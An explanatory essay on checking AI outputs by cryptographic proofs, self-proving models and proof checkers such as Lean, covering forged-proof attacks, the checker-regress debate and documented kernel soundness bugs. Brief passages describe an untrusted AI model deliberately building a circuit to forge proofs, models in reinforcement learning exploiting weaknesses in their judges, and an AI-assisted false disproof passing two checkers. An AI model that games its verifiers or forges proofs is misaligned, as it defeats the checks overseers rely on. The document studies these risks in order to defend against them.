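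*DiFR* calls the method impractical and estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer from the 13B model would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts a separate pass for every token. A language model of this type can process a finished text in one pass, so in principle one proof could cover the whole answer. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that the same system can prove a run on a 2,048-token text in under 15 minutes, but even that is far too long for a chatbot or for a company whose agents take hundreds of actions a second.

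Adding processors doesn't always speed up proving. In the experiments in *zkComposer*, proving stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads because the threads were all waiting for data from memory. *NanoZK* ran out of memory on a component called attention, which needed more than 128 gigabytes at a width of 512, compared with a width of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that long texts still take a lot of computing resources, and that steps other than multiplication and addition can use most of them.

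Checking only a sample of the run takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the company commits to every intermediate value in the run, then reveals the values along a random path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44. However, users have to assume that a different model would produce noticeably different values along the path, which the cryptography does not guarantee.

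Researchers are also working on proofs about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a certificate for the outcome of training a language model. The certificate takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. The benchmarks used the dimensions of real models but made-up input numbers, so they measure speed and don't certify any actual training run.

### Forged proofs

In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked the Fiat-Shamir method itself. Proofs that the method is secure treat the hash function as a completely random function, which no real program can be. The cryptographer Matthew Green calls such ideal models "bogus" in his post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025). Cryptographers have long known of protocols that are secure under this idealisation but insecure with any real hash function. All the earlier examples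 were designed to fail, whereas this attack works on a popular protocol based on GKR.

The attack works because a circuit can compute a hash function. A specially built circuit can compute in advance which question the hash will produce, and make a false answer pass on that question. Given any circuit and any output, Khovratovich and colleagues can build a second circuit that computes the same function but lets them prove that output, even if it is false. Since the two circuits always give the same results, testing them wouldn't show which one allows the false proof.

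In his blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the situation "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks. That is reasonable if an honest engineer wrote the circuit, but less reassuring if an untrusted AI model supplies both the program and the proof, because the model could build such a circuit on purpose. Users can reduce this risk by getting the circuit from someone else.

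Other recorded failures don't require such ingenuity. Firsov and Livshits cite a survey of more than 140 bugs, most of them from security audits. A common type is the *under-constrained circuit*, which leaves out a necessary condition. Suppose a circuit has to prove that 7 divided by 2 is 3 with remainder 1. It must check both that 7 = 2 × 3 + 1 and that the remainder is less than 2. Without the second condition, a prover could claim that the answer is 1 with remainder 5, and even a flawless verifier would accept it.

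L2BEAT, a website that monitors blockchain systems, records a case from June 2025 in which RISC Zero's zkVM lacked a condition that affected every instruction involving three registers, the processor's small storage slots. Engineers use automatic tools to look for missing conditions, but several of these tools share a solver that also had a fault until February 2026. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes this fault.

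Another common mistake is to leave a value out of the data that the prover hashes. The prover can then choose that value after seeing the questions. Linea's verifier had this fault, and in June 2026 an AI auditor found the same fault in the proof system of Starknet, a blockchain network that held about $400 million in users' assets. Sun (2026) explains in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that the system adds up totals from different parts of the circuit and requires the result to be zero. One of the totals was missing from the hash, so a prover could choose it to make the sum zero. The auditor used this to forge a proof of a multiplication with the wrong answer, and both of the system's verifiers accepted it.

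Only an authorised prover could have exploited the fault, so no assets were at risk. Outside experts had audited an earlier version in July 2025, when the value was still in the hash, and engineers had formally verified some of the circuits. A reorganisation of the code in June 2026 introduced the fault. An audit or a machine-checked proof applies only to the version examined, a limit that matters more when AI tools change code every day.

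Nobody had to trust the AI auditor's judgement in this case, because anyone could run the forged proof through the verifier and see it accepted. Sun's company develops the auditor and has an interest in showing that it works. The company also maintains a zkVM called OpenVM. That same July, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that a rival AI auditor had found a critical bug in one of OpenVM's libraries. A malicious prover could have used the bug to forge results in programs that relied on that library, though the proof system itself was unaffected.

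Some faults let a prover combine valid pieces into a false proof. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes how the verifier for Jolt, a zkVM, accepted an intermediate result without checking that it came from the previous step. A forger could join two consistent fragments into a proof of a run that never happened. Succinct Labs' zkVM, SP1, had a related problem in its recursive verifier, which checks proofs inside another proof. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026), a prover could get the recursive verifier to accept a partial proof that the ordinary verifier would reject.

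### A formally verified zkVM

Succinct Labs announced in October 2025 that SP1's circuits for 62 processor instructions were formally verified in Lean. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) checked the published proofs and found complete, correct ones for 51 of the 62 instructions.

| Type of instruction | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
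| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 |
| Memory | 11 | 4 |

Lean's kernel worked properly throughout, but some instructions had no theorem at all, and some proofs contained steps marked as unfinished. Because of a copying mistake, one theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel correctly accepted the theorem, even though it proved nothing about the circuit. Other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the rule for loading one. An audit assisted by a language model found the contradictory assumption and the wrong rules.

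Gunton started with a standard set of tests, which showed that SP1 handled one jump instruction incorrectly. The fault could stop the system from proving a valid run, but it didn't allow forged proofs. The verification effort had aimed only to rule out forgeries, and its theorem for this instruction excluded the problematic inputs by assumption. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports seven more faults in three zkVMs that also made valid runs fail or give the wrong result. Running large numbers of generated programs exposed them.

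Gunton notes that the contradictory theorem was easy to fix and that the circuit behind it had always been correct. So these gaps are evidence that users should have trusted the verification less, not that SP1 was broken in 11 places.

### Security based on a conjecture

Many succinct proofs also depend on an unproved mathematical claim. To make cheating easy to detect, the prover uses an *error-correcting code* to expand the data into a longer table, so that even a small change in the data changes many positions in the table. The verifier then checks a random sample of positions to test whether the table is close to a correctly encoded one.

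Mohnblatt (2025) explains in *Proximity Gaps* that designers must choose a threshold δ, the fraction of positions in which a table must differ from every proper encoding before the test reliably rejects it. In a simplified version, each position the verifier checks has at least a chance δ of exposing a bad table. If the code doubles the length of the data, the theoretical limit for δ is one half. At that limit, each check halves the forger's chance of success, so 128 checks give 128-bit security. Mathematicians have proved the test secure only up to about δ = 0.29, where the same security takes 256 checks. Many designers used values above 0.29 anyway, assuming that a *proximity-gap conjecture* was true.

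In November 2025, several groups showed within a week that the conjecture was false near the limit. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions that deployed systems rely on. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simple counterexample for codes built from regularly spaced points. However, *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved that the desired property does hold up to the limit for codes built from randomly chosen points.

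Mohnblatt estimates that using settings just outside the disproved range makes proofs 2 to 3% larger, while using settings with proven security doubles their size. Kadianakis warns that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, so a forger would need about a millionth as many attempts. Kadianakis set a target of 128 bits of proven security for Ethereum's zkVMs by the end of 2026.

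Nobody knows whether the test is secure in the region between the proven range and the disproved one. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) collect the remaining questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation announced a contest in which people use AI agents to prove better bounds for one of these problems (*Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*). Entrants can't change the theorem's statement, and Lean's kernel checks every proof.

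### What the proof leaves open

If a company's model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the company could attach a valid succinct proof that this model, with these weights, gave that answer, and the answer would still be wrong. Similarly, a proof that a particular AI reviewer returned "no errors found" would rule out that someone had edited the verdict or substituted a cheaper model, but the user would still depend on the reviewer's judgement.

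Knowing which model ran can still be useful if somebody has tested that model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies proofs about a model's average properties, such as its accuracy or how often it gives harmful answers. Combined with zkML, these proofs could show customers that the model serving them is the one that did well in the test.

A proof of execution can establish that a claim is true if the program that ran was a sound checker. For example, a succinct proof that Lean's kernel accepted a 13-million-line file would let readers rely on the result without running the kernel. They would have to trust the succinct-proof system in addition to what they already trust in Lean.

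Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that AI systems attach a machine-checkable proof that an output complies with published rules. They built working examples for tax calculations, the behaviour of self-driving cars and explanations of recommendations. Their method does not cover free prose, the authenticity of the inputs or the correctness of the rules, so a tax calculation based on a forged receipt could pass.

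### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues train models to prove that an answer is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it. They call these *self-proving models*. In their example, a student asks an algebra question, and a model that scores 90% on algebra tests answers 42. The student can't tell from the score whether 42 is right, but could tell from a proof that a simple verifier accepts.

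They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must therefore divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger. If the model had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have worked, because adding or subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6. This verifier has a soundness error of zero, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer.

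Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. *Transcript learning* trains the model to imitate proofs that the verifier has accepted. Adding *reinforcement learning* has the model generate its own proofs and reinforces the choices that led to accepted ones. The most successful method also included intermediate steps of the calculation in the training examples.

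| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to give proofs made the model slightly less accurate, but it let users tell which answers to rely on. With the best method, they would accept 96% of the answers, all of them correct, and reject the other 4%, more than half of which were also correct.

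In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to exploit weaknesses in whatever judges its work. A sound verifier prevents this because, however much the model trains, it can't get a false answer accepted more often than the soundness error allows. This guarantee doesn't apply to verifiers that are trained models, as in some proposals for debate between AIs.

In theory, the approach works for any yes-or-no question in PSPACE, because every such question has an interactive proof. In practice, the model must also be able to find the proofs, and its trainers need either a supply of accepted proofs or a model that already succeeds some of the time. The approach works well for greatest common divisors because a classical algorithm produces both the answer and the proof. Systems that write Lean proofs also fit the definition, with the Lean kernel as the verifier. Each model in the experiments learned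 a single task, and Amit and colleagues leave a general model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work.

Every such task needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Someone then has to write a verifier for that definition by hand and prove that its soundness error is small, which Amit and colleagues expect a human to do. For now, these requirements rule out open-ended questions such as whether a new AI model is safe to release.

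## The argument that every checker needs another checker

Even if a person writes a verifier by hand and proves it sound, a sceptic can ask who checked that proof, and then who checked the checker. Ancient writers credit the Greek philosopher Agrippa with the general form of this challenge. Anyone who defends a belief has to give a reason, and that reason needs its own. The chain of reasons either goes on forever, returns to a belief it has already used, or stops at one that nobody has defended.

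Harvey Abramson applied the challenge to software in a letter of November 1979, printed in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The designers of Euclid, a programming language, expected people to prove every Euclid program correct. Abramson imagined a program verifier written in Euclid and run on itself. He asked why anyone would believe it if it output "Verified", since a verifier so faulty that it accepted every program would also accept itself. If a higher-level verifier checked it, that verifier would need checking too, "and so on, ad infinitum".

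Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A check gives people a reason to trust a result only if they have a reason to trust the checker.
2. Only another checker can give them that reason.
3. The chain of checkers has to stop somewhere.
4. So every checked result depends on a checker that people have no reason to trust.

The weak step is the claim that only another checker can supply a reason to trust a checker. People can also get reasons by reading a short program, trying it on cases with known answers, or working through a small certificate by hand. They may still make mistakes, so some trust remains. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, whose attack on program verification Abramson was supporting, had made a different case against it. They replied that Abramson's point was technically correct but did not necessarily make verification meaningless.

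### Belief as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describe how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. The mathematician who proved it explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers put the argument in their own words, generalise it and use it in other fields. Each step is a chance to notice a mistake. A formal proof that a program is correct goes through none of this, because it consists of thousands of lines of tedious detail. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they write. They conclude that people must either believe such a proof blindly or not believe it at all.

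This is a fair description of mathematics, and people are even less likely to read millions of lines written by AI. But the conclusion doesn't follow if people can have good reason to believe a proof without reading it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in another of the 1979 letters that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a "general election" can't decide which.

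Some of the paper's own examples show that the social process can work badly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans. If both groups had written formal proofs of their results from the same consistent axioms, a sound checker would have rejected at least one of them and identified the line where it failed.

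De Millo and colleagues also predicted that nobody would ever verify a large, real program. Engineers have since verified seL4, the core of an operating system. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recounts that an anthology's editor relayed a colleague's complaint about the earlier paper's "polemical overreach".

Their warning about overconfidence has held up better. Designers who are sure that a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so any failure that does happen is much worse. The paper calls this the "Titanic effect". Euclid's designers, for example, made no special provision for errors in running programs, because they expected verified programs to have none.

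Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proof is a social activity but argue that formal verification can support it. For example, more than 700 people have contributed to Lean's main library, by Hales's count. They use one another's definitions, and the kernel checks the individual steps.

### A fault that the source code does not show

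People who inspect a checker read its source code, but a computer runs the executable file that a compiler makes from that code. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed that the executable can contain a fault that does not appear in the source.

1. Thompson changed the source of the C compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
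2. Thompson added a second change. When the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both changes into the new executable. This is possible because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text.
3. Thompson compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler, and removed both changes from the source.

The source was now clean, but when people used the installed compiler to build a new one from that source, the new compiler contained both changes. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. An attacker could do the same with other software that handles programs, or with the low-level instructions inside a processor. A compiler could target a proof checker instead of the login program and make it accept a false theorem.

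However, Thompson's attack requires somebody to alter the compiler, and the altered compiler has to recognise the program it targets. A compiler altered to corrupt Lean's official kernel would probably not recognise a checker that a sceptic writes next year in another language. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), Robert Pollack points out that checking a formal proof is simple enough for sceptics to write their own checker. Doing so partly meets Thompson's demand, although the sceptic still needs a compiler.

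David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes a method for checking a compiler, called *diverse double-compiling*. Engineers who have a compiler's source code and suspect that its executable, A, contains something hidden also need a second compiler, T, from a different origin.

1. They compile the source with T, which gives an executable X. Its machine code differs from A's because T translates programs differently, but X should behave as the source prescribes.
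2. They compile the same source with X, which gives Y.
3. They check that A reproduces itself when it compiles the source, and compare Y with A bit by bit.

If A has no hidden changes, A and X implement the same source code and must translate the same input in the same way, so Y is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, it copies them into its own output and Y doesn't match A. The method requires a compiler whose output depends only on its input. T can be slow, and an accidental bug in it will usually cause a false alarm at worst. Engineers have to trust only that T doesn't insert the same hidden changes as A. They still have to read the source, since a match shows only that the executable corresponds to it.

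### Proofs about programs and the machines that run them

The philosopher James Fetzer objected that even a perfect proof applies only to an algorithm, which is an abstract object, and not to the running program. A running program is a physical process, which people can know only from experience. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

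That is correct if "guarantee" means certainty. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise replied that every application of mathematics has this gap between a model and the world. He agreed that people who verify programs often confuse the model with the machine. But people build computers and understand them well, so models of computers tend to fit better than most.

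Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers Fetzer's argument valid only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. seL4's engineers still test its speed, its unverified configurations and the assumptions in its proof. Testing also has limits, because success in one case may reveal little about the next. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

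Fetzer's objection also applies to the hardware that runs a proof checker, but a mathematician who follows a proof on paper relies on eyes and memory, which are physical too. A random hardware error could make the checker pass a bad proof only by turning a rejection into an acceptance, and it would be unlikely to do so again on a different computer.

### The 2026 restatement

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, some with Lean proofs. In response, *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) extended the 1979 argument from programs to theorems. It makes three objections, about specification, regress and usefulness.

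The objection about *specification* is that an AI model may prove the wrong statement. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. An AI model that chooses a slightly wrong definition can produce a valid proof of a different statement from the one intended.

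Pollack accepts this problem, but notes that a person can judge what a theorem means by reading only the statement and its definitions, not the whole proof. DeMillo and Lipton predict that, for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". But Lean accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September.

The list under *regress* contains four things a user must trust: the AI model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. If the kernel is sound, the user doesn't need to trust the model's reasoning, and needs to trust the translation only where it affects the statement being proved. The user does have to trust the compiler and kernel, although a second checker built with a different compiler reduces the reliance on both.

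DeMillo and Lipton cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as evidence that the automated process is fragile. But according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the three papers retracted because of a sign error had no Lean code. Those retractions are therefore evidence about AI-written papers without a formal check.

In July, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to "shared architectural blind spots." But according to the Lean Language Reference, nanoda did not have the kernel's fault, and the proof also had to exploit an unrelated fault in nanoda, which others had reported independently. DeMillo and Lipton cite Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which begins by remarking that nanoda "somehow"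 missed the error.

The difference affects how much a third checker would help. If the two programs had shared a blind spot, a third with the same design might well have had it too. Because their faults were unrelated, an attacker would need to find a separate one for each checker. A capable AI model may manage this, but the case is not evidence that independent checkers fail together. Disagreements between checkers also help people find faults, as Lean (2026) notes in a presentation.

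DeMillo and Lipton make a stronger argument when they warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". When millions of lines of proof rely on one small program, the kernel, a fault in it could let false theorems into any part of a library, whereas a mistake in one paper affects only that paper and whatever builds on it.

But errors are also easier to repair with a kernel than with referees. Once programmers have fixed a kernel, anyone can rerun it on all the stored proofs and find the ones that no longer pass, whereas nobody could ask referees to reread every paper they had approved. Rechecking Lean's main library takes about half an hour of processor time.

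### Lean as an authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results checked in Lean but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but Friedman would not claim to *know* that a result is true without studying the proof and being convinced by it.

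By this standard, mathematicians also don't know most of the published results they cite, because they rely on referees to check them. But an outsider can challenge a formal proof checker's verdict more easily than a referee's. A referee usually reads a paper once, in private, and nobody can repeat that reading exactly. When Hales submitted the original proof of the sphere-stacking conjecture in 1998, a team of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led the project that produced the formal proof. Anyone can check a formal proof again, including people who hope to find an error.

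Someone who runs an external checker on a Lean proof no longer has to trust whoever reported that Lean accepted it, but still relies on the checker.

Unlike a kernel, referees can ask whether a definition is sensible and whether the result is worth publishing. They are also harder to attack by brute force, because an AI model can't send the same referee a million drafts the way it can privately try a million proofs on a kernel.

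### Correct proofs that nobody understands

DeMillo and Lipton's objection about usefulness applies even if the specification and the software are perfect. They argue that a proof is valuable because other people can use its ideas elsewhere. If nobody can read a proof, people learn from it only that the theorem has been verified.

Unlike the regress argument, which is about correctness, this objection is about understanding. A theorem may be true even if nobody understands its proof, and adding another checker won't make the proof clearer. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) explains that mathematicians have traditionally tied a statement's validity closely to their understanding of it, and that systems like Lean are meant to separate the two. DeMillo and Lipton combine them again when they write that an unreadable machine-made proof "fails to function as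 a proof at all".

How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want from the proof. A bank that uses a verified program needs it to work and can do without an elegant argument, but a student looking for a new technique may gain nothing from the same proof. DeMillo and Lipton point out that mathematicians honoured Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, although others had first proved it half a century earlier and nobody needed the new proof to believe the theorem.

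Understanding can still help people judge correctness at one point, when they check the statement. Someone who knows about solids with holes is more likely to notice that a formal definition of "polyhedron" accidentally includes one.

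## Errors found in proof checkers and verified software

The regress argument shows that any proof checker could be wrong, and bug reports give some idea of how often checkers have been. The most serious reports contain a proof of *False*, a statement that proof assistants define to have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts such a proof can be made to accept a proof of anything.

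### Proof assistants before 2026

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) quotes an estimate that people had found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). Several of these bugs concerned the *guard condition*, a test meant to ensure that functions that call themselves eventually finish. A gap in this test can make a contradiction provable. For example, if Rocq accepted a function f with f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1.

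News of such bugs was one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during Lean 3's entire release history. Lean 4 kept that kernel but added features to make it faster, including nested inductive types and built-in projections, and the additions introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs tend to be in places that nobody tested because the programmer never thought of the error.

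Paper proofs about a checker's logic can also contain errors. While formalising the theory behind Lean's kernel, Carneiro found an error in his own earlier proof that every expression has essentially one type. That result is now a conjecture again. His proof that Lean's logic is consistent still holds, because it can avoid the faulty step.

Mizar, an older system, had a small team, and its source code was not public. A programmer who rewrote its checker line by line in Rust found four ways to prove False. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) explains them, and Mizar's developers have since fixed all four. Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes on the blog Machine Logic that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that a "monstrous" new one could turn up tomorrow.

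These counts depend on how closely people looked. Somebody found Mizar's four faults by going through every line, and another checker may have no known faults only because nobody has examined it as closely.

### Testing programs that people had proved correct

Engineers also use proof assistants to verify ordinary software, and testing can show how well the verified programs work. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) describes three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant that at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

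One of those compilers was CompCert, which comes with a Rocq proof that its machine code behaves as the C source prescribes. The proof did not cover the whole compiler, and Csmith found errors in the unproved parts that made CompCert produce wrong code. The proved parts were much more reliable. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers' finding that CompCert had none of the errors in the middle stages of translation that every other compiler had. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, even after about six years of processor time.

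In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers have to coordinate: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, many of which could crash servers or produce incorrect results.

The number of bugs alone can be misleading, as Faria (2017) pointed out in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Faria quoted Fonseca and colleagues, who found the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the computer. Fonseca's team also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

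In both studies the proofs held, but users could still get wrong results from code next to the proved part. Someone who hears that a program is "verified" needs to know which parts the proof covers.

### An AI model searches for proofs of False

In March 2026, Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to search several proof checkers for ways to prove False. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Before then, people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq.

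The counts show that a publicly available model could find soundness bugs with an expert's tips. It found none in Lean's kernel, but that doesn't show the kernel was the soundest of the four, because the tips were more helpful for some systems than for others. A soundness bug was found in Lean's kernel within four months.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

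On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It had no unfinished steps, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. De Moura later wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes.

The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An *inductive type* is defined by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list. An inductive type is *nested* when it appears inside another type in its own definition. For example, a family tree could be defined as a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's kernel handles this by generating a special version of the list type that holds only family trees, and checking it together with the definition of a family tree.

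Some types also take a *phantom parameter*, an argument that none of their data depends on. When the kernel generated its special version of such a type, it dropped this argument because nothing in the new version mentioned it. The kernel then checked only the new version, so it could miss an expression in the dropped argument that broke the typing rules. The false disproof used such an expression to derive a contradiction.

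Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the fault, because the elaborator checks those arguments before the kernel receives them. However, a program inside a Lean file can send a definition directly to the kernel. The kernel is supposed to protect users even if the elaborator is faulty or bypassed, but it relied on the elaborator for this check.

nanoda did check the phantom argument, but it had a different gap. A *projection* is an expression that takes one component out of a larger value, such as the first half of a pair, and nanoda did not verify the name of the type that a projection claimed to be using. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the one place where the official kernel didn't look. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and the current version no longer had it, but the disproof passed a version that was a week old.

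The two faults are unrelated, but they fit together so precisely that the match looks deliberate. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel's fault had only just become available.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

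The comparator tool, which Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources, did not stop the disproof, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2. Comparator's sandbox protects against code that interferes with Lean while it builds the proof, but here the harmful part was the definition itself. The definition was exported from the sandbox intact, and the official kernel accepted it again. A user who also ran an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have been safe, but adding lean4lean would not have helped, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and had the same fault.

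### Other faults in Lean's kernel

Three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, issue 14484. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026). The kernel checks definitions for stray variables (ones that nothing in the definition introduces), but it skipped this check for *opaque* definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. To exploit the bug, hostile code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. Comparator prevents this, so its users were not affected.

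After the Collatz case, the developers went through the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's notes on version 4.33.0, released on August 10, 2026, list twelve changes. Five repaired soundness faults, including the two already described. Four of these faults were in the kernel and one was in the module system, which controls what files share. Only two of the five could get past comparator when it was run without an external checker. Most of the other changes were precautions against faults that nobody had yet demonstrated.

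In September, Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) listed fixes for three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

| What Lean failed to ensure | Where | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| That the answer to "are these two expressions equal?" doesn't depend on earlier questions | Kernel | nanoda rejects both known exploits |
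| That it rejects an expression when it can't tell whether the expression is a proposition | Kernel | nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably doesn't have the fault |
| That a counter used to manage memory never passes its maximum and starts again | Runtime, the code that supports running Lean programs | No effect on checkers that don't use Lean's runtime |

The equality fault is unusual because each result of the kernel's direct equality test was correct. That test is conservative and sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal. The kernel also combined earlier results, so after finding that a equals b and that b equals c, it would accept that a equals c even if the direct test would have failed. The same check could therefore give different results at different times, and a specially built definition used this to make the kernel generate two contradictory rules.

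The fault about propositions involves a rule that all proofs of the same statement count as equal. One proof that a number less than 10 exists might use 3 as its example, and another might use 4. If users could extract the example from each proof, the rule would imply that 3 = 4. The kernel therefore has to block users from extracting data from proofs, so it must identify which expressions are proofs. When it couldn't, it returned "not a proposition" and skipped the safeguard.

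This case is better evidence for DeMillo and Lipton's worry about shared blind spots than the Collatz case they cited, because a single trick got the same false proof past two separately written checkers. Lean4lean seems to have been unaffected, although it derives from the official kernel and might have been expected to share its faults. Knowing who wrote a checker and what they copied helps in guessing which bugs it shares with others, but the guess can be wrong.

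### Faults around the kernel

The faulty counter was in the Lean runtime rather than the kernel's own code, but the kernel runs on that runtime, so the bug could make the kernel accept a false proof on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean's developers also found that old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, could make Lean unsound in rare cases. Lean versions 4.34.0 and later will not build with them.

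Gopinathan found another fault in the runtime when he tested lean-zip, the compression library that Claude wrote and proved correct in Lean. He describes the test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! He removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent doing the testing would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent, also a Claude model, used *fuzzing*, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and completed more than 105 million runs.

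The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files. This part had no theorems and did not check a file's stated size, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size could crash the program. The other was in the Lean runtime, which did not check whether a requested amount of memory was too large to represent. It could reserve about 23 bytes and then try to read a vast amount of data into them. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this fault, so it affected far more than one library.

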